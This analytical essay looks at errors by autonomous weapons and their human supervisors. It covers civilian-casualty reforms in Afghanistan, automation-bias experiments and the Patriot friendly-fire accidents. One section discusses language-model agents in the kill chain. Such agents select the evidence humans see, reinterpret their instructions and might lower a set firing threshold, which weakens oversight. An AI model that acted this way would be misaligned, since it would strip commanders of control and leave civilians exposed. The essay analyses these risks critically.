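### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that compound

A weapon can sometimes undo a person's mistake. Suppose planners send the notional munition on 1,000 missions, each time to a small box around a single vehicle that they believe is a launcher, and they are wrong 50 times. A weapon that struck the middle of the box would make 50 mistaken engagements and 950 correct ones. The munition first compares the vehicle with its target profile. If it attacks 90% of launchers (h = 0.9) and 2% of other vehicles (f = 0.02), it attacks only one of the 50 wrong vehicles, but it also fails to attack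 95 of the 950 launchers.

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), Devitt, Scholz and colleagues want designers to use this effect deliberately. Their "protective AI" would look for people and things a weapon must not attack, such as someone surrendering or a tent marked with a red cross, and call off the strike if it found any. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents that killed or hurt civilians, most of which were caused by human error. In 2015, for example, American forces in Afghanistan attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital that was on the list of places not to strike.

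Software that recognised medical symbols might have prevented some of these attacks. But Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured marking may not show up on an infrared sensor. The software would also sometimes call off a lawful attack by mistake, and an enemy could protect a launcher by painting a red cross on it.

In these examples the weapon works properly and catches a human error. Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose planners wrongly include a type of fire engine in the target profile, but a software fault prevents the munition from recognising fire engines. Nobody is hurt, so both errors go unnoticed. If an engineer then fixes the software, the munition will start attacking fire engines.

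A check does little good if it relies on the same information as the original decision. Suppose the planners drew boxes around those 50 wrong vehicles because of a false report that the enemy had mounted launchers on yellow lorries. The same report led them to add yellow lorries to the target profile. The munition now recognises the lorries at its usual hit rate and attacks 45 of the 50. Neither the planners' error rate nor the munition's hit rate has changed, but the false report affected both decisions, so there are 45 mistaken engagements instead of one.

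People can compound a mistake in the same way without any autonomous weapon. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, describes a case from Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in February 2010. A special forces team received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two vehicles driving towards the team and assumed these were the attackers. They watched for about three and a half hours as the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres away. Analysts watching the video told the crew that children were present, but the team on the ground never learned this. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The original warning had influenced both the choice of target and how people interpreted what they saw afterwards.

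Errors may also be only partly correlated. In one of Jacques's examples, a munition has a 10% chance of attacking a false target of unknown type, but the chance is 5% for some types and 20% for others. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the object is probably one of the more deceptive types, and a second munition has a 14.5% chance of making the same mistake. An army that required two munitions to agree before attacking would therefore attack about 1.45% of false targets, compared with 1% if the errors were independent.

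The value of this second check also depends on the place. Jacques simulated pairs of munitions with powerful warheads, treating their errors as independent. Where false attacks were rare, requiring the two to agree lowered the chance of destroying the target from 72% to 70%, because the pair sometimes rejected the real target. Where the false-attack rate was ten times as high, this requirement raised the chance from 20% to 49%. A human supervisor would be another such check, and would have to notice things that the weapon and the planners had missed.

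### Where the model breaks down

In the two-stage model, h and f are fixed properties of the weapon, but in practice they change with the surroundings, as Shaya's experiments with radar images showed. If the engineers trained the drone's software mostly on pictures of open country, f might double near the town, and the drone would make 16 mistaken engagements there instead of 8. A poor choice of place can therefore increase both the number of objects the weapon could mistake for targets and the chance that it mistakes each one.

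The model also assumes that the weapon examines each object once. If the drone circled the remote box ten times and its errors were independent on each pass, the chance of attacking any given lorry would rise from 2% to 18%, and the expected number of mistaken engagements from 0.8 to 7.3. The software would probably give the same lorry a similar score each time, so the real figure should lie in between. A longer search can still greatly increase the expected number of mistaken engagements, even when nothing in the box has changed.

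The enemy also does not react in the model. If a commander never uses the drone near towns, the enemy has a reason to move launchers there, and an army that uses the drone only in good places will miss more and more targets. Iraqi forces put military equipment in protected sites during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper from Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the US Joint Staff. An enemy could also raise C by scattering dummy launchers around the box.

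Finally, the model counts every mistaken engagement the same, whether the drone hits a parked crane or a full bus. Rosario mentions that a false target might be a hospital. Some correct engagements also kill bystanders, which is more likely near the town. A commander who wanted to use the model would need separate values of C and f for buses, ambulances and empty lorries, with a weight for each. Jacques's version already allows for several types of false target, partly so that planners can estimate harm to civilian vehicles.

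### Planning in Afghanistan after 2009

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, provides some real-world evidence of what can happen when commanders try to prevent mistakes during planning. The evidence applies only indirectly to autonomous weapons, because ISAF's soldiers and pilots made the engagement decisions themselves.

ISAF adopted stricter procedures in 2005, 2007 and 2008, but incidents with many civilian casualties continued. In May 2009 an incident in Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, changed how the force planned its operations.

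In CNA's examples, planners paid more attention to what might put civilians at risk in each operation. They placed snipers in key positions beforehand, so that troops would need artillery or bombs less often. They also used surveillance to learn what normal life in an area looked like, which made soldiers less likely to mistake ordinary activity for something hostile. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible. In one case, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four people moving rocks on a ridge, one apparently carrying a weapon, who turned out to be girls cutting grass with sickles.

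CNA thinks the changes worked largely because they moved some critical tasks to an earlier stage, so soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. In terms of the two-stage model, planners chose better places and tactics and also reduced the rate at which soldiers misidentified people.

War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, whose author helped recommend the reforms, reports that the number of civilians killed by ISAF fell by 69% by 2012. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Protecting Civilians Is a Crucial Policy for U.S. Military, Report Says* gives another common figure, that American and NATO forces caused 39% of civilian deaths in 2008 and 9% in 2012. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a share can also fall when the other side kills more civilians.

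The reforms don't seem to have made ISAF less effective. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties", and CNA adds that effectiveness improved in some contexts. One would expect this if the force had mostly been correcting mistakes. If it had simply become more reluctant to shoot, it should have let more targets go.

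Another possible explanation is that avoiding civilian casualties has a military benefit. If killing civilians provokes further attacks, preventing those attacks can make up for some missed targets. Felter, Shapiro and Berman, in *What Can An Academic Tell American Soldiers In The Field?*, describe a briefing at which a researcher showed McChrystal's staff how much violence to expect after ISAF caused civilian casualties. The two-stage model leaves out this benefit, which may not apply in other wars. Felter and Shapiro argue that in a conventional war between states, civilian casualties do little to stop an army from winning. An army in such a war might have to give up more to reduce civilian casualties by the same amount.

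The evidence also has weaknesses. ISAF made many changes at once, during a large increase in troops. Reliable casualty figures begin only in 2009, the year of the reforms, so there is no good baseline. An earlier military study with nearly the same title as the Joint Staff paper, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), warned that its data ranged from robust to nonexistent. CNA's account draws heavily on the Joint Staff paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

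A drawback could also have gone unnoticed, because an insurgent who escapes when a soldier holds fire may never appear in any record. Lawrence (2021), a military historian, accepts in his series *So What Does My Book Say About Afghanistan?* that tighter rules were producing good results, but finds it harder to tell how much they were helping to win the war. Better planning probably prevented many deaths, but it is less certain that it had no drawbacks.

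CNA also cites a comparison from Afghanistan, where drones had a rate of incidents with civilian casualties ten times higher than crewed aircraft, despite having high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit damage. CNA blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and suggests that confidence in the drones had led forces to use them with inadequate procedures. The comparison covers only one period, and part of the gap could be due to drones and crewed aircraft flying different kinds of mission. If CNA is right about the cause, the better equipment did more harm because people trusted it too much when they planned its use.

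## Whether a human supervisor catches the weapon's mistakes

An army that worries about its drone's mistakes can have someone watch it and call off attacks that look wrong. Adding this supervisor to the two-stage model takes two more numbers. The supervisor stops a share c of the mistaken engagements and, by error, a share v of the correct ones. On average:

correct engagements = (1 − v) × h × T

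mistaken engagements = (1 − c) × f × C

Suppose the supervisor stops half of the mistaken engagements (c = 0.5) and a tenth of the correct ones (v = 0.1).

| | Correct engagements | Mistaken engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Remote box, no supervisor | 9 | 0.8 |
| Remote box, with supervisor | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Box near a town, no supervisor | 1.8 | 8 |
| Box near a town, with supervisor | 1.62 | 4 |

Near the town, the supervised drone still makes 4 mistaken engagements, five times as many as the unsupervised drone in the remote box. In this example, the choice of place matters more than supervision. To match the remote drone's 0.8 mistaken engagements, the supervisor near the town would have to stop 90% of the mistakes. Even then, the drone would make only two correct engagements for each mistaken one, compared with eleven in the remote box. To match that ratio, the supervisor would have to stop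 about 98% of the mistakes.

Supervision does the most good near the town, where the drone should not have gone. There, the supervisor prevents 4 mistakes and loses 0.18 hits. In the remote box, the supervisor prevents 0.4 mistakes and loses 0.9 hits, or a little over two hits for each mistake avoided. That is still fewer than the five hits lost for each mistake avoided under the strict threshold in the previous section.

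A supervisor can't simply decide to have a high c. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong and interprets them based on past experience and how serious they think an error would be. A nervous supervisor who stops every doubtful attack raises both c and v. A supervisor who decided each attack by coin toss would halve both the mistakes and the hits, so the same share of the remaining attacks would be wrong.

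### What c depends on

To stop a mistaken engagement, the supervisor has to look at it, recognise the mistake and get the order through in time. If the chances of success at these steps are 80%, 70% and 90%, the chance of stopping the engagement, c, is about 0.5, although no single figure looks alarming.

Time and workload affect all three, as in the earlier example of ten missiles reaching a ship together. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) add in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that time limits, workload and stress can also worsen automation bias. A hurried supervisor may therefore examine fewer attacks and trust the weapon more on those they do examine.

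A supervisor works best with independent information, such as a second camera or a scout on a hill. One who sees only the image the software scored could still catch its stranger errors, but many errors look plausible, such as mistaking a crane for a launcher. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

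People can also become worse at supervising a machine when it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Tesla's former president Jon McNeill described the effect after trying the company's Autopilot, which steers a car but needs an attentive driver. In an email that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote, he said he got so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

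So c may be lowest where the weapon works best. In the remote box, only about one attack in twelve is wrong, and a supervisor could easily get used to agreeing. Near the town, four in five are wrong, which should make the supervisor suspicious. If that suspicion raised c to 0.8, the drone would still make 1.6 mistaken engagements there, twice as many as it would make unsupervised in the remote box. A supervisor who noticed that most attacks were wrong ought to recall the drone rather than keep judging attacks one by one.

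### Experiments on trusting and distrusting the machine

Research on how people use a machine's advice gives some idea of realistic values for c and v. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then usually got advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

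People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds and when the adviser was supposed to be well tested, and less often if they had done well during practice.

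The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The curve is also less certain at the high end, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

People can be far more compliant when they have nothing to check the advice against. In the first of two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified it from memory, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell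 from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than guessing.

Those participants could rely only on a shaky memory and the robot, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't mean to model real targeting, but a supervisor who sees only a dot on a map and a confidence score is in much the same position.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when people could see the scene themselves. In 2024 they had 81 Australian officer cadets watch short films as if through the sight of a remotely controlled gun. In each film a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the cadets could shoot if they identified hostile intent. Some films had correct or incorrect labels on objects, like those that image-recognition software produces.

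Incorrect labels didn't significantly mislead the cadets, and correct ones didn't significantly help them, though they needed help. In one set of films, they were much more likely to shoot a stranger carrying a camera than to hold fire on one carrying a rifle. The cadets may have ignored the labels because the experimenters had warned them that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

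Automation bias seems to depend on who the participants are and whether they care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

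Soldiers may do better than civilians for the same reason. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still in testing, while this made little difference to the civilians.

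Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' AI instruction at West Point may explain the result, but they can't prove it. The Army selects its cadets, and the ones tested were volunteers. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the trials counted and followed wrong advice in 3.9%. For the civilians, the figures were 45.1% and 9.0%. The comparison is probably misleading. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Because "following" advice meant changing one's answer, a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would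 then count as having rejected correct advice. The figures don't measure how often people rejected a correction they needed.

Better evidence of distrust comes from two experiments, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky, one of the experimenters, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no sign of automation bias, but warns against relying too heavily on one study.

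This counts against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It isn't evidence that they catch its mistakes, because a person who is warier of all AI recommendations will reject more good ones as well as more bad ones. In the model, wariness raises both v and c, and the difference in approval rates doesn't show which rises more.

All these experiments are also limited because participants had to choose an answer, approve a strike or pull a trigger. None of them watched a weapon that would attack unless they stopped it, a task in which a moment's inattention is enough to let a mistake through. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The results are therefore stronger evidence about people in the loop than about people on the loop.

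### Who answers for a mistaken override

A human supervisor who is there to prevent a weapon's mistakes can also override it when it is right. Suppose a ship's gun is about to fire at an approaching missile. The officer on watch mistakes the missile for a friendly helicopter and switches the gun off, and the missile kills twelve sailors.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp assume that states will field autonomous weapons only after confirming that the weapons can comply with the law of war, but they still want people to be able to intervene. Their example is a Soviet officer in the Cold War who chose not to report an incoming missile attack, although the computers rated the data as highly reliable. The alarm was false, but if the missiles had been real, overriding the computers on the same evidence would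 have been disastrous.

Jensen and Sharp would therefore judge an override by the circumstances and not by its result. They would not hold an officer responsible for an intervention that was justifiable at the time, even if it turns out badly. But an officer who intervenes without good grounds, and so stops a proper attack or causes an unlawful one, should be held personally responsible.

That seems fair to the officer on the ship, but it could make supervisors too passive. Jensen and Sharp themselves expect people to hesitate to intervene, since an army buys such a weapon because it judges faster and more accurately than they do. A penalty for wrongful intervention gives supervisors another reason to hesitate. People already tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Jensen and Sharp propose no matching penalty for unreasonably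 failing to intervene, so a supervisor who thinks mainly about a later inquiry will let the weapon fire.

The choice of where to deploy the weapon also affects how a supervisor's record looks. In the remote box, the supervisor in the model stops 0.4 mistaken engagements and 0.9 correct ones, so 69% of the interventions are mistaken. Near the town, the figure is 4%. The two supervisors are equally skilled, but the one in the well-chosen place looks incompetent. An inquiry that ignored this would discourage supervisors most on the best-planned missions. It would do better to ask what the supervisor could see, how long they had, and whether a mistaken engagement would have been bad enough to justify losing two launchers to avoid it.

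### When the commander takes advice from software

The same biases can affect the decision to deploy. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* describes military decision-support systems that can propose targets, estimate the collateral damage of an attack and suggest courses of action. A commander who draws a search box because a program recommended it is in much the same position as the people in these experiments. The Israeli study is more direct evidence about this commander than about someone watching a drone, because its participants were deciding whether to approve strikes.

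A bad recommendation at this stage can do more damage than one bad engagement decision. Suppose planning software wrongly recommends the drone for ten boxes near towns, and the drone makes 80 mistaken engagements if no one intervenes. A commander who rejects half the bad recommendations would cut this to 40, as would a supervisor who stops half the mistaken attacks in flight. Together they would cut it to 20, provided they don't both rely on the same software's picture of the area.

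The commander usually has more time than the supervisor, but AI can take up that extra time by producing more proposals. Shereshevsky's example is a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. At that rate the AI would propose 18,250 a year. If 5% of the human process's proposals and only 1% of the AI's were wrong, the staff would have to catch about 5 bad proposals a year from the human process and about 180 from the AI.

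Fewer people may be there to catch the weapon's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues describe an American corps in which twenty people using an AI-based system called Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. Some of those two thousand would have noticed errors as they handled the information. The demand for targets also grows as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after two weeks commanders have worked through their target lists and want more (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026).

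Shereshevsky has a different worry about volume, that software could lead to much more destruction even if every target is lawful and none is attacked by mistake. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. Software could remove that limit. As Shereshevsky says, this argument is theoretical, and nobody knows whether armies in a bitter war would destroy less without the software.

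We can't easily establish how carefully commanders check an AI system's proposals in a real war. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed out that *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports from Gaza of operators approving targets from an Israeli system, Lavender, in as little as 20 seconds. Such quick approval fits poorly with the claim that soldiers distrust AI. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human judgment was the choice of confidence level, which people made before any operator looked at a name.

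The software may also leave options out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on a screen full of them. The commander can still refuse, but the program has already determined which alternatives the commander considers. Rejecting bad proposals does not recover a good one that the software left out.

### Agents that choose the evidence

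In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some AI agents will displace human judgment from the most important steps of the kill chain, even if a person approves every strike. The "kill chain" is the military's name for the steps from detecting a target to attacking it.

These agents use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to plan a task, operate other tools, check the results and try again. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, which combines radar, video, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. A commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which. With older software, someone would have had to program that goal in advance.

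Davidovic picks out four features that make these agents useful and also hard to control:

- *Initiative*: the agent decides when to send another drone for a better look and when to ask a person.
- *Interpretation*: it works out what an ambiguous report means, and even what its own instructions require.
- *Goal-directed behaviour*: it breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them when conditions change.
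- *Dynamic memory*: it uses past observations to interpret new ones.

In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent recalls that tree shade once made a vehicle look a different colour, and so goes ahead with less confidence. For the notional munition, this would amount to the software lowering the firing threshold that the planners had set.

The argument rests on Davidovic's claim that human judgment should at least help explain why a particular outcome occurred. Information about the targets usually explains why one was chosen over another. If an agent collected, interpreted and filtered this information, the explanation lies mostly with the agent.

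Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the objection that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out the suspect's solid alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor made the decision, the officer's selection of evidence explains the error.

The analogy is a good one, though people already filter information for each other. Commanders have always depended on what their staff pass on, and in the Uruzgan attack described earlier, analysts saw children on the video but the team on the ground never learned of it. When an agent does the filtering, investigators can't ask anyone why a report went missing. This supports Davidovic's claim about responsibility better than it supports any claim about accuracy, because an agent might well lose fewer important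 reports than a tired staff does.

The experiments suggest that final approval isn't always a formality. The Israeli participants treated AI and human recommendations differently, and more detail changed their decisions. But they could respond only to the detail they were given, and Holbrook's participants, who were given none, mostly deferred to the AI. Neither experiment involved an agent that selects the evidence, so neither tests Davidovic's claim directly.

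The claim also depends on which step the agent takes over. If a commander chooses the remote box based on scouts' reports, and an agent fuses data only inside it, the commander's judgment explains why there are 0.8 mistaken engagements rather than 8, but not why the drone hit one particular lorry rather than another. The crew of a simple radar-hunting weapon can at least foresee which radars would satisfy its written rule, but they can't do this with an agent that reinterprets its instructions as it goes. If that agent also proposed the box, the commander's own judgment explains little of the outcome.

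Davidovic doubts that people could oversee such an agent in real time without using another agent. This is convincing for the thousands of small steps in data fusion, but less so for the final proposals. If an agent proposes fifty targets a day and an officer needs half an hour to check the original images for each, the work takes 25 hours, which four officers could share. They could confirm that an image shows a launcher, but they would find it much harder to notice a report that the agent had discarded, such as a report that a family had moved in next door.

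It is uncertain how soon this will matter. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, but Davidovic concedes there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language-model agent. The Pentagon does plan to use such agents, and its AI strategy of January 2026 includes developing them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

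Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends relying less on human approval as a safeguard where it can't be effective. The alternatives include tougher testing and fixed limits that the language model doesn't interpret. Examples would be a search boundary that the agent can't redraw and a firing threshold that it can't lower. Neither helps if the boundary was wrong from the start because the agent left something out. To catch that error, a commander needs at least one source that doesn't pass through the agent, such as a scout, or an officer whose job is to search the raw reports for reasons not to launch.

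## Accidents with Patriot and Aegis, and which decision failed

An accident with a highly automated weapon usually has several causes. To tell whether the deployment decision or the engagement decision failed, an investigator has to ask who could have corrected each cause, and when. Accidents with two American air-defence systems are well documented. Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

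### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

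The RAF's inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed many contributory factors without ranking them. The right-hand column below assigns the main ones to the stages used here.

| What the inquiry found | Where the cause belongs |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were far too broad for Iraq | Design, or settings if the Army could have narrowed them before the war |
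| The rules of engagement didn't stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified | Deployment |
| The battery was operating while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Deployment |
| Nobody had loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used | Deployment |
| The published route home ignored the positions of the Patriot batteries | Deployment |
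| The computer classified a descending jet as a missile | Machine |
| Crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | Supervision |

The machine's part was small in one sense. The Tornado's flight met the criteria in the software, so the computer did what its designers had told it to do. It didn't make the engagement decision either, because the crew launched the missile. (The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means that it was cut off from its headquarters.)

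Another cause was a fault in the Tornado's IFF transponder, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that this type of IFF had performed very poorly throughout the war and that exercises had already exposed the problem. Planners who know that transponders fail can allow for it, for instance with safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the board recommended. The missing signal was therefore partly a deployment problem as well as an equipment fault.

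The crew's share of the blame depends on how long they had. The RAF inquiry gives them about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different stages of the engagement. In a minute the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than decide whether to trust the screen. According to the inquiry, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been risky for a crew who believed a missile was coming at them.

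Their training had prepared them badly for that choice. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined. Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

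Hawley also found that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Engineers hadn't fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training and procedures didn't cover it. This makes the table's right-hand column a little misleading, because an officer who sends a battery to Kuwait can't allow for a weakness that nobody has mentioned. A failure to pass on test results then shows up later as a mistake in both deployment and supervision.

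### An order to get ready

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Published accounts differ on who or what decided to fire.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the accident. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone else more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. In this account, people decided to engage based on bad information.

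Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless someone stops it. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and when it switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, the seeker found the F/A-18.

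If Hawley is right, the officer unknowingly activated an autonomous weapon by ordering the launchers readied, an act equivalent to turning the firing key on an Aegis ship. The weapon then made the engagement decision. Hawley puts much of the blame on the design, because Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few ways to influence what it did. The settings were also at fault, because the precaution taken after the first accident made it possible for an officer who forgot the mode to activate the weapon without meaning to.

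It is hard to choose between the two versions. Central Command's summary came from a formal investigation, but according to the Post it didn't explain how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. A false track would explain that rather well. Hawley had studied the accidents for the Army in 2004, reading documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewing people who knew the system, but he published this version more than a decade later, in what he calls a mostly personal story. The versions also overlap, since the command centre may have issued an order that its officers understood as "prepare" and that investigators, looking at the result, recorded as "launch".

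Under either version, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. They ran the same kind of software, and if the same interference affected both, the second report added little independent confirmation.

The accounts also differ on what happened to the officers. Central Command said that nobody would be disciplined. Hawley says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence only looked clear in hindsight. Both accounts can be true, since commanders don't have to follow a board's recommendation. It seems odd to single out the last person who could have intervened when, on Hawley's account, that person hadn't understood that the weapon was live.

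### Two losses in 41,000 flights

Patriot's error rate in Iraq was very high as a share of its engagements but very low as a share of friendly flights. American batteries fired at eleven objects, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly jets, so 18% of the engagements were mistaken. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same month, and one was lost for every 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the chance of a mistaken engagement at about one in a million or less per observation.

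This is the base-rate problem from the two-stage model. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so even a tiny false-engagement rate meant that a large share of the attacks were mistaken. The board concluded that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation were poorly suited to these conditions, although heavy missile attacks would have required automatic operation.

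One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile, but Patriot works lower down, among airliners, returning bombers and other aircraft. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success led the Army to rely on it. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished paper in 1992.

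The Army was right to deploy Patriot. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles hurt anyone. The mistakes were in the settings and preparations: the classification criteria were too broad, the batteries operated in automatic mode in crowded airspace, and they lacked information about the wider situation. Automatic mode might have been the right choice in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and hardly any friendly flights.

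### What changed afterwards

After the second accident, the Air Force first barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction appeared to do no harm. If Iraq had fired another, the restriction that reduced the risk of mistaken engagements might also have kept Patriot from intercepting the missile.

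Slower changes followed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters, and software that was better at classifying objects and matching radar tracks. The RAF's commander recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over what Patriot did.

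Hawley's 2007 review reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. A decade later, Hawley wrote that similar errors kept occurring in tests, particularly when events didn't go as planned. Crews were now learning to question the computer's classifications, which he considered an important improvement. But their training wasn't much longer, and the Army still moved them to other jobs before they became highly skilled at this one.

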